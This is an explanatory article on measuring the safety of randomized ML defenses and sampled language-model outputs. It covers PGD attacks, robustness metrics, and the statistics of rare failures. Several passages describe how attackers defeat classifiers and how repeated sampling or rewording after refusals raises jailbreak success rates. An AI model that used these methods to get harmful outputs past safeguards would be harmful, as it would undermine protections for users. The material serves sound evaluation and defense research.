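# Measuring the Safety of Randomized Defenses and Sampled Model Behavior

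## Randomized defenses, sampled answers and what counts as a failure

Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Designers of some image classifiers try to make deliberate manipulation harder by adding random noise to a picture, or resizing it by a random amount, before the classifier chooses a label. Language models write text one small piece at a time, usually drawing each piece at random from a range of likely candidates. Evaluating the safety of such a system means estimating how often it fails, and a single test gives very little information about that.

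Suppose a chat model refuses a certain dangerous request 99% of the time. A tester who asks once will probably see a refusal, but a user who asks the same model 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Many of the methods for testing such systems come from research on image classifiers, where the typical failure is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a model err. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some distance measure and that the classifier labels incorrectly.

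Researchers define "close" with a number called the perturbation budget, written as ε. For images, this budget usually limits the change to any single pixel value. Colour values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all the values at once, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Real attackers need not respect such a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the setting is highly limited, but they defend it as a minimum because a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

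Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that does most harm. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write in one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its true label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The attack moves each value a small distance α in that direction, and the projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget. The procedure is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Athalye and colleagues repeated the step between 100 and 10,000 times, depending on the case.

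Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for a network they had trained on adversarial examples. Such a figure means little without the attack and its budget. Robust accuracy is also an average over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% does not show which samples are easiest to attack.

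### Where the randomness enters

The simplest randomized defense transforms the input. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took images 299 pixels wide, enlarged each to a random size of up to 330 pixels, and placed it at a random position inside a 331-pixel frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns per image. An attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels, so shifting the arrangement should make the perturbation lose its effect. In one test, a strong attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 100% to 0%, but with random resizing and padding added, the network's accuracy on the same altered images was 96.9%. That attacker did not know about the defense. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attack would take all 12,528 patterns into account, but judged this computationally impossible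 and tested attackers who used one pattern or a small set.

Diffusion purification puts much more machinery between the input and the classifier. A diffusion model is a generative model that produces images by starting from noise and removing it little by little. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification, under the name DiffPure. The first step mixes the suspect image x with fresh random noise n:

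x(t\*) = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the chosen noise level t\* rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise by working backwards from t\* to zero, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise level must be high enough to remove the adversarial perturbation but low enough to preserve the content that determines the correct label.

DiffPure has two sources of randomness, the initial noise and the random terms in the backward steps. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes the initial noise as the only random component, which does not match Nie and colleagues' equations. Making a run repeatable requires fixing both sources of randomness.

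In a language model the randomness sits in the choice of words. The model assigns a score u to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the usual formula, with temperature T:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A second setting, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. This p is a threshold, unrelated to the failure probability p below. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because text that maximizes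 probability tends to fall into repetitive loops, while text sampled from the full distribution becomes incoherent.

These settings change how often a model fails. Suppose the first token determines whether the model complies, and at temperature 1 the model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with a compliant phrase 1% of the time. At temperature 0.8 the compliant opening falls to about 0.3%, and at 0.5 to 0.01%. Greedy decoding never produces it, and neither does top-p with a threshold of 0.9, because the refusal alone covers 99%. Real answers depend on hundreds of such draws, so the effect is rarely this clean, but a test under greedy decoding can still show zero failures for a model that fails regularly in use.

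Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that greedy decoding is the dominant setup in research on language-model robustness and object that it does not match how chatbots run in practice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared greedy and sampled answers to 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with greedy decoding, and gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each.

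### The coin-flip model

All three systems allow the same simple description. Fix the input, and each run is the flip of a coin that comes up "failure" with an unknown probability p, the per-attempt failure probability. An attempt is one submission of an input that the system answers with fresh randomness; resubmission means sending the same input again in the hope of a different outcome. If the flips are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is

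1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.01, this gives 1% for one attempt, about 5% for five, 22% for 25, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. These figures all describe the same system and differ only in the number of attempts.

The same arithmetic shows how a short test can miss failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls a request a "hidden failure" if it yields no failure in the first five answers and at least one in the next twenty. For a request with p = 0.01, the first five answers contain no failure with probability 95%, and the next twenty contain at least one with probability 18%, so roughly one such request in six would count as a hidden failure.

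The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not if the operator fixes the random seed so that every run uses the same draw. Resubmitting the same request then achieves nothing. Lucas and colleagues found that a fixed-seed classifier's accuracy stayed flat as attempts accumulated, while the randomized version's accuracy declined. Fixing the seed does not remove the failures, though. In the running example, one seed in 100 would make the model comply with the request every time. The formula also assumes that p is constant, but p can change when an attacker rewrites the request after each refusal.

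### Input, system and judge

Test results vary for three reasons, which need different remedies. Inputs differ in difficulty, the system's randomness changes the output for a given input, and the result depends on who or what judges whether that output is a failure.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard identity to separate the noise due to the system's randomness from the noise due to the choice of inputs. If p is the probability of failure on a given input, then total variance = variance of p between inputs + average of p(1 − p) over inputs. Suppose one model fails on each of 100 requests with probability 1%, while another always fails on one of them and never on the other 99. A tester who sends each request once should expect one failure from either model, and the total variance is the same. It comes entirely from the system's randomness for the first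 model and entirely from the inputs for the second. After 100 answers per request, the first model will have failed at least once on about 63 requests, and the second still on only one. Which of these numbers an evaluator should report is a separate choice. Collecting more answers per request reduces the noise from the system's randomness, but reducing the noise from the choice of inputs requires more requests.

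The third source hardly arises for image classifiers, because each test image comes with a correct label. For free text, the evaluator needs a judge to label each answer, which can be a person, a rule or another model. Angell and colleagues define p as the probability that the judge marks a sampled answer to a fixed request as harmful, so p depends on the choice of judge.

Sampling many answers to each request can greatly increase the measured failure rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording. In the baseline test, no request counted as a failure under any of the judges. They then drew 100 answers to each request at temperature 0.8, the default of the software they used. At least one answer counted as a failure for 100% of requests under a keyword rule, which fails any answer without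 a listed refusal phrase, and for 50% under a language model judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which helps explain the gap between the two judges.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. The share of prompts that received different safety decisions across the 20 settings was 32% with one judge model and 27.3% with another.

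Sampling more answers does not remove a judge's bias. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) models a score as the sum of effects from the test scenario, the generated answer and the judge, plus a residual. The scenario and answer terms shrink with more data, but the judge term shrinks only with more judges, and adding judges does not remove a bias they all share. The same structure applies to safety tests, though the reported effect sizes do not, because the paper's benchmarks grade the quality of answers rather than refusals.

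### Why a failed attack proves little

Mądry and colleagues define a model's robustness by the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. Nobody can compute that worst case for a large network, so evaluators run an attack, which searches for failures, and use the worst perturbation it finds. The search can miss worse perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on real robust accuracy. A stronger attack can only lower the measured value.

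*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-examined the random-resizing defense of Xie and colleagues at a perturbation budget of 2/255. The defense kept 36% accuracy under the original type of evaluation but less than 1% under a stronger attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at a larger budget. Their attacker knew everything about the classifier and the defense except the random draw for each run. They averaged gradients over many draws because a single draw gives a misleading direction. Of nine defenses from one leading conference that year, they broke six completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, so some high figures did reflect real robustness, but readers could not reliably tell which ones from the original evaluations.

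Random testing without an attacker is even weaker. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion runs, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

A test of any system can miss a failure because the attacker never tries the input that would work. With a randomized system, the attacker may also try that input and happen to get a refusal even though p is well above zero, as 99 testers in 100 would in the running example. Repeated runs on the same input reduce this second risk at a rate that can be calculated exactly, but they don't reduce the first, which depends on how well the attacker searched. A successful attack is better evidence than a refusal because one genuine failure shows that p is above zero for that input, though it doesn't show how large p is. With free text, even this holds only if the judge labelled the answer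 correctly.

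## Choosing which failure rate to measure

A randomized classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so one run per image does not show whether an attack works, as it would for a deterministic classifier. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) therefore argues that it no longer makes sense to speak of a fixed set of adversarial examples for such a system, and defines the attacker's success rate over submissions. An evaluator who runs every input several times gets a grid of passes and failures, and can reduce it to a single number in several ways.

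### Three metrics

Take S inputs with N runs each, and let Aᵢⱼ equal 1 if run i on input j fails and 0 if it does not. Then

average robustness = 1 − (1/NS) · Σⱼ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

worst-of-N robustness = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

majority-vote robustness = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ Vⱼ

where Vⱼ equals 1 if the most common label over K runs on input j is wrong.

Average robustness fits a system that processes each input once, such as a baggage scanner. It gives the expected share of correct decisions, provided the test inputs resemble the real ones. Worst-of-N robustness, with N set to ten, fits a face-recognition login that allows ten tries. Majority-vote robustness fits a system that classifies K noisy copies of each input and returns the most common label, provided the evaluator uses the same K as the operator.

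If a spammer can retry without limit, the number of attempts needed to get past the filter is more informative than worst-of-N robustness. As N grows, worst-of-N robustness falls towards the share of inputs whose per-attempt failure probability p is exactly zero, and that share may itself be zero if the system has random noise. For small p, the spammer needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of success: roughly 7 if p is 10%, 700 if p is 0.1% and 700,000 if p is one in a million. Whether 700,000 attempts is a safe margin depends on how much it costs to send a message.

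### Three systems with the same average

In system A, every input fails 10% of the time. In system B, one input in ten always fails and the rest never do. In system C, one input in seven fails 70% of the time and the rest never do. All three have 90% average robustness.

| System | Failures in one run | Inputs that fail at least once in 10 attempts | Inputs that fail an 11-run majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
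| A: every input has p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| B: one input in ten has p = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C: one input in seven has p = 0.7 | 10% | 14% | 13% |

The vote in system A fails only when at least six of the eleven runs fail, which is rare at p = 0.1. Voting lowers the failure rate for inputs with p below one half and raises it for inputs with p above one half, which is why system C does worse under a vote than on a single run. The vote column assumes that all failures produce the same wrong label. If they are spread over several labels, the vote fails less often.

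For a given average failure rate, the number of inputs broken after N attempts is highest when every input has the same p, as in A, and lowest when each p is either 0 or 1, as in B. So a system with 90% average robustness can fail on between 10% and 65% of inputs after ten attempts. An evaluator who puts the average failure rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ gets 65% for all three systems, which is correct only for A. One run per input cannot distinguish the systems, but two runs start to, because both runs fail on 1% of inputs in A, 7% in C and 10% in B.

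A voting system that draws fresh noise for each submission is still random. With the 11-run vote, an input in system A has about a 0.03% chance of failure per attempt, so an attacker needs about 2,300 submissions for an even chance of success instead of 7. The operator has to perform eleven runs for each submission.

### Judging only the averaged prediction

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argue that evaluators should not judge a randomized defense by single runs at all. Their own defense uses an energy-based model, a network that gives low values to natural-looking images. It moves a suspect image through 1,500 small noisy steps, mostly towards lower values, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. If T(x) is the randomly cleaned image and f gives the classifier's scores for each label, they define the defended classifier as

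F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

which is the average score over all possible runs. F is deterministic even though T is random. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the average of enough runs comes close. Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted label varied when they averaged about 10 runs, yet was consistently correct when they averaged about 150.

Hill and colleagues wanted to avoid counting random errors as successful attacks. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, the evaluator checks the label after each step, and each check has a 1% chance of a random error. The chance of at least one error is 39%, and an evaluator who stops at the first error records a success even if the perturbation did nothing. Hill and colleagues averaged 15 runs at each step and rechecked every apparent success with 150 runs. Their defense kept 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this procedure, at a perturbation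 budget of 8/255.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, restate the position and measure the noise in single-run results. In three trials of DiffPure on the same 60 images under attack, one run per image gave robust accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%. Averaging 50 runs per image gave 55%, 57% and 58%. Averaging does not always raise a defense's measured accuracy. For an energy-based model, going from one run to 50 raised accuracy on unaltered images from 72% to 86% but lowered it on attacked images from 7.8% to 6.1%. The strong attack had pushed p above one half on most of the images, as in system C.

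However, F describes the deployed system only if the operator averages predictions over many runs, and at 150 runs of 1,500 steps each, a single classification takes 225,000 steps. An operator who runs the defense once per image may have something like system A, where the averaged prediction can be right on every input even though ten attempts per input break 65% of the inputs.

Averaging scores can also give a different result from voting. If two runs favour the correct label by one point each and a third favours a wrong label by five, voting picks the correct label but averaging picks the wrong one. An evaluator should use the same rule as the operator.

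A stable metric does not make up for a weak attack. Du and colleagues evaluated a smoother version of the energy-based defense, using 50 runs per image throughout. Its robust accuracy was 49.8% when the attacker used approximate gradients and 6.1% when the attacker used exact ones.

### Judging the worst of N runs

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues consider an attacker who needs only one success, such as someone trying to log in as another person. They judge a defense by the worst of N runs, with N = 10 in their experiments, and advise defenders to make N at least as large as the number of resubmissions they expect. The attack's success rate was strictly between zero and one for 46.3% of the images they tested on DiffPure, so a single run on any of those images could have either succeeded or failed.

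The objection from Hill and colleagues applies here, because worst-of-N robustness counts accidental errors along with those the attacker caused. Even on unaltered images, Wang and colleagues measured 91% average robustness for DiffPure but only 77% in the worst of ten runs. The operator of a login system has no reason to care whether an error was accidental or caused by the attacker, since either one lets an intruder in. Anyone measuring how much damage the perturbation did should report worst-of-N robustness on both unaltered and attacked inputs.

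The timing of the N runs also matters. The DiffHammer algorithm evaluates the attacked image after every step and returns the lowest robustness it has found. This rule can overstate resubmission risk when applied image by image. Suppose an image has a constant p of 0.1%. Over 150 steps with ten runs each, the probability of at least one failure would be 78%, but in ten fresh attempts it would be only 1%. Du and colleagues avoid this in their own tests by saving the attacked image and evaluating it separately after the search ends. An evaluator measuring worst-of-N robustness can do the same by running the saved image N more times.

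### The objection to a cap of ten

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, agree that one run per image hides the resubmission risk, but they object to both metrics in *DiffHammer*. They argue that a limit of ten tries assumes the operator blocks the attacker after the tenth. Filters for spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material may keep no record of earlier submissions, so a sender can retry indefinitely. They add that average robustness mixes up failures of single runs with the robustness of inputs, and that a few fragile inputs can dominate it. They propose that the system classify several purified copies of each input and return the majority label, and that evaluators report majority-vote robustness.

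Their point about averages is correct for anyone who needs to know which inputs are unsafe, since systems A and B have the same average. But the average is still useful for the scanner that screens each bag once, because it is the expected failure rate whether the failures come from many bags or a few. Majority voting also discards information. An input with p = 0.4 passes a 101-run vote about 98% of the time, so it looks almost as safe as an input that never fails. If that input is a spam message and the filter runs only once per attempt, the message gets through on 40% of attempts.

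Ten is an arbitrary value of N for a spam filter. The direct fix is to report results for a range of N, or the per-attempt failure probability of each input. Voting lowers the chance of success on each try but doesn't limit the number of tries, so a spammer who can automate 2,300 submissions still has an even chance of getting past the voting version of system A.

The more serious problem is that voting changes the system being tested. Nie and colleagues designed DiffPure to purify an image once and classify the result. A majority-vote score measures a different system, which takes K times as much compute to run. The score can never be lower than worst-of-N robustness on the same runs, because a wrong majority always includes at least one wrong run. An operator could therefore raise the published figure just by changing the metric. Kassis and colleagues instead present voting as a replacement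 for the single-run defense, report both metrics, and describe an attack that also defeats the voting version.

### Removing the randomness

From the same arithmetic, Lucas and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that designers should avoid randomness where they can. They call the attacker's advantage the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

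Lucas and colleagues compare a randomized classifier with a copy that uses one fixed random draw for every prediction. Averaged over possible draws, both have the same accuracy on the first attempt. The randomized version withstands N attempts on a given input with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, while the fixed version gives the same answer every time. Fixing the draw turns system A into system B, so ten attempts break about 10% of inputs rather than 65%. They state the inequality for each input separately, but it holds only on average. On an input where the fixed draw fails, the fixed version does worse than the randomized one.

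They measured the effect on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided the results into groups of various sizes, and treated the most common label in each group as one prediction. For the deterministic version, they used the same noise for every prediction. The randomized version was less robust at every group size, including the 100 copies used in the original work on smoothing. The attacker in this experiment only resubmits the image without optimizing it, so repetition alone accounts for the lower robustness.

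A second set of experiments tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who does optimize. Lucas and colleagues ran projected gradient descent against randomized and fixed-seed versions of three defenses:

- For randomized smoothing, the two versions reached the same robust accuracy once each prediction used about five noisy copies.
- For an earlier energy-based defense, the two versions were nearly identical whether it used one, two or five parallel clean-up runs.
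- For DiffPure, robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the system alternated between two patterns and 88% with full randomness. Three alternating patterns were enough to match full randomness.

The first two results support Lucas and colleagues' claim that the protection comes from something other than unpredictability. The DiffPure result is less clear. They emphasize that the fixed version kept 76% of the robustness, but it still lost 21 percentage points, which is a large drop. Either randomness gives real protection, or it disrupts the attack's gradients and a better attack would close the gap. An attacker who knows that the system alternates between two patterns could optimize against both, so the jump from 67% to 83% may partly reflect the limits of the attack. Later attacks have also brought fully randomized DiffPure well below 67%.

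Deterministic systems are also easier to evaluate. Lucas and colleagues searched small one- to six-dimensional slices of the space around an image by trying every point on a grid, then checked whether a gradient attack found the same weak spots. On an undefended network, one run of the gradient attack found 92% of the images that any search had shown to be vulnerable. On a network with a deterministic defense called k-Winners-Take-All, it found only 63%, while the grid search found 95%. The defense had hidden adversarial examples from the gradient attack without removing them. This comparison would be much harder to interpret for a randomized system, because a point that passes once may fail the next time.

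Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took a similar view in *RobustBench*, their public ranking of robust image classifiers. They accept that randomization can improve robustness, but they excluded randomized models, partly because standard attacks work less well on them and partly because "even the definition of robust accuracy differs". To test randomized models, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing one random draw and confirming that the attack succeeds, then gradually restoring the randomness and measuring how the success rate falls. If the attack fails even with the draw fixed, the attack itself is probably broken.

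Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue the opposite in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treat attack and defense as a zero-sum game and show that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their randomized defense reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

Both sides can be right, because randomization can help against an attacker who gets one try but hardly help against one who can keep trying. Suppose two classifiers have different weaknesses, and no single perturbation fools both. An attacker who knows which one is in use always succeeds. If the system instead picks one at random for each attempt, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding on a single try, but a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

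Fixing the draw also has drawbacks. An attacker who learns the seed can search privately for inputs that fail and then submit one that is certain to work. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomized smoothing loses its formal guarantee when the draw is fixed, and that randomness helps against attackers who see only the system's outputs and must learn from repeated queries. Many real attackers are in this position. A fixed draw also stops only resubmission of the exact same input. In the fixed version of system A, someone who submits ten different inputs still has about a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

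*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to combine voting with determinism. The designer draws several sets of random numbers in advance and reuses them for every input, running the classifier once with each set and returning the majority label. With eleven stored draws, about 0.03% of the inputs in system A would fail, and resubmitting the others would not change their labels. System B would still fail on 10% of inputs. An attacker who obtained the stored draws could look for an input that fails on six of them, so this defense also needs testing against an attacker who knows the draws.

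### When attempts are not independent

Deployed systems often break the assumptions behind 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the true risk can be lower or higher than the formula gives.

With caching, as with a fixed seed, a hundred identical submissions produce only one random draw. *ADS-C* (2026) relies on this to protect a classifier from being copied through its outputs. The method perturbs those outputs in a way that depends only on the input, so the copier can't average out the perturbation by repeating a query. The drawback is that an input that gets a wrong answer gets it every time. Such protection can also be fragile if the system treats every edited input as new, because changing one pixel or adding a space to a message may then be enough to get a new draw.

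Blocking shortens the sequence of attempts. Suppose each unsuccessful attempt leads to a block with probability b, and the attacker otherwise continues without limit. The overall chance of success is

p / (p + b − pb)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 100% if the operator never blocks anyone, 36% if each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the attacker blocked (b = 0.2), and 10% if the first failed attempt always does. A worst-of-ten test would give 65% in all three cases. The calculation assumes that a blocked attacker cannot open another account.

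When users learn from refusals, the probability p that an attempt succeeds rises from one attempt to the next. If p stays at 1%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 5%. If each rewording doubles p, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, that chance is about 28%. A test that resubmits the original request five times would miss most of that risk. To measure it, an evaluator has to let the tester see each refusal and change the request, and count the whole sequence as one trial.

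## Deciding how many samples to draw

Whichever metric an evaluator chooses, it depends on each input's per-attempt failure probability p, which the evaluator must estimate by running the system repeatedly and counting the failures. Short tests often miss rare failures. If an input fails 1% of the time, the probability of seeing at least one failure in ten runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so about nine in ten such tests would find no failures.

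### What a clean record proves

Suppose n independent runs on one input produce no failures. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows, so the evaluator can rule out every p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is 25.9% after ten clean runs, 2.95% after a hundred and 0.30% after a thousand.

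Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 medical paper that recommended reporting such a bound for complications that had not yet occurred, because a complication that is absent from a sample can still occur. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same bound to a detector of AI-written text. To show at 95% confidence that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 human documents, an auditor must test 2,995 of them and get no false alerts.

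The table gives the number of runs for several limits, including tests that allow one or two failures.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| p is below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| p is below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| p is below 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Often the requirement covers many attempts together. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 attempts at or below 5%, p must satisfy (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, which means about 0.005% or less. Showing that takes about 58,400 clean runs, or about 58 for every attempt the claim covers, and this ratio is the same for any number of attempts. A test with only as many runs as there will be attempts in use supports almost no claim, because 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a 95% chance of at least one failure in the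 next 1,000.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If many evaluators tested systems this way, at most 5% of them would report a bound below the true p. The probability that p lies below the bound for a particular system also depends on how plausible different values of p were before the test, so it can differ from 95%.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If the limit is 0.01% and the true p is half that, 29,956 runs will produce no failures only 22% of the time, rising to 74% if p is a tenth of the limit. An evaluator who expects a few failures should therefore plan a longer test that allows for them.

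Evaluators have to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that p is below 1% and plans 299 runs. One run fails, so the evaluator extends the test to 473 runs, then to 628 after a second failure. Each of these tests alone would pass a system with p = 1% about 5% of the time, but an evaluator who extends the test this way would pass it about 9% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions* requires a fixed audit size and notes that stopping based on the results needs a sequential procedure instead.

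### Error bars for small tests

When some runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson interval generalizes the zero-failure bound. For k failures in n runs, its lower end L and upper end U solve

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At p = L, a result of k or more failures has a probability of only 2.5%. At p = U, a result of k or fewer does. One failure in 100 runs gives an interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, and two failures in 20 give 1.2% to 31.7%.

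A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so if none of the n samples fails, its upper end is about 3.7/n instead of the one-sided 3/n. Someone who only needs to show that failures are rare can use the one-sided version, as long as they state in the published result that it is one-sided.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues computed these intervals for a language model's harmful replies to one fixed prompt. They saw four harmful replies at temperature 1.0 but none at 0.7, so the lower end of the interval at 0.7 stayed at zero. An interval therefore applies only to the prompt and sampling settings tested.

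Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 · √(rate · (1 − rate)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this type of error bar for language-model evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that the formula fails on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

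The true success rates were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, but the formula does much worse for rare failures, because its interval shrinks to zero width when a test shows no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, 37% of 100-run tests show no failures, and the formula gives each of them an interval from 0% to 0%.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary and prefer either the Wilson interval, which is an improved approximation, or a Bayesian interval. But the extra width is worth having when the claim is that failures are rare. If n is large and none of the n samples is a failure, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit is about 2.7/n. A system with p exactly at that limit would produce no failures in n samples 6.7% of the time, instead of 5%. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview of this literature, describes the adoption of such methods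 as uneven.

An upper bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a model that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model appeared to have forgotten them under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the expected leakage was above 10%. The model may leak often on those questions, or the test may have drawn too few samples. Even after 28 answers with no leak, the zero-failure bound is 10.1%, so a bound should be reported with the number of runs and failures.

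Measuring a small failure rate p takes far more runs than bounding it. The standard error of the observed rate over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). Relative to p, that is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If p is 0.01%, that means about a million runs, or 3.8 million if the 10% is to be a 95% margin instead of one standard error. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 importance samples per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

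The number of samples needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure a model's usual behavior or find rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three answers per prompt because the most common label among three matched the most common label among 20 for 95.1% of prompts. The match rate was 92.5% with one answer and 97.8% with ten. But three answers will often miss a rare failure. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, the majority of three answers will be safe 99% of the time, and at least one will be harmful only 14% of the time.

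### Estimating survival over M attempts

Suppose an evaluator has seen k failures in N runs of an input and wants the probability that M attempts on it produce no failures. This is (1 − p)ᴹ, where p is the probability that a single attempt fails. The plug-in estimate substitutes k/N for p. With two failures in 20 runs and M = 10, it is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%.

On average the plug-in estimate is too high, because the curve (1 − p)ᴹ is convex (it bends upwards) and errors in p that cancel out on average do not cancel in the survival estimate. If the true p is 10%, the input survives ten attempts 34.9% of the time. Underestimating p by five points gives 59.9%, which is 25 points too high, while overestimating it by five points gives 19.7%, which is only 15 points too low. Over many 20-run tests of this input, the plug-in estimate averages 43%.

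An unbiased estimate comes from treating M of the N runs, picked at random, as the attacker's attempts. The share of all possible picks that contain no failure is

C(N − k, M) / C(N, M)

In the example, both failures have to be among the ten runs left out, which happens with probability 10/20 · 9/19, or 23.7%. The estimate is unbiased because any M runs are M independent attempts, so the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ᴹ, and averaging over all the picks doesn't change that expected value.

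DiffHammer (Wang et al.) proves in Theorem 2 that this estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate, and that an unbiased estimate exists only if N is at least M. The second result holds because the average value of any estimate based on N runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, whereas (1 − p)ᴹ has degree M. No formula applied to five runs can therefore be right on average about ten attempts. The paper also proves that the plug-in estimate is too high on average when N is at most M. The convexity argument extends this to every N, although the bias shrinks as N grows.

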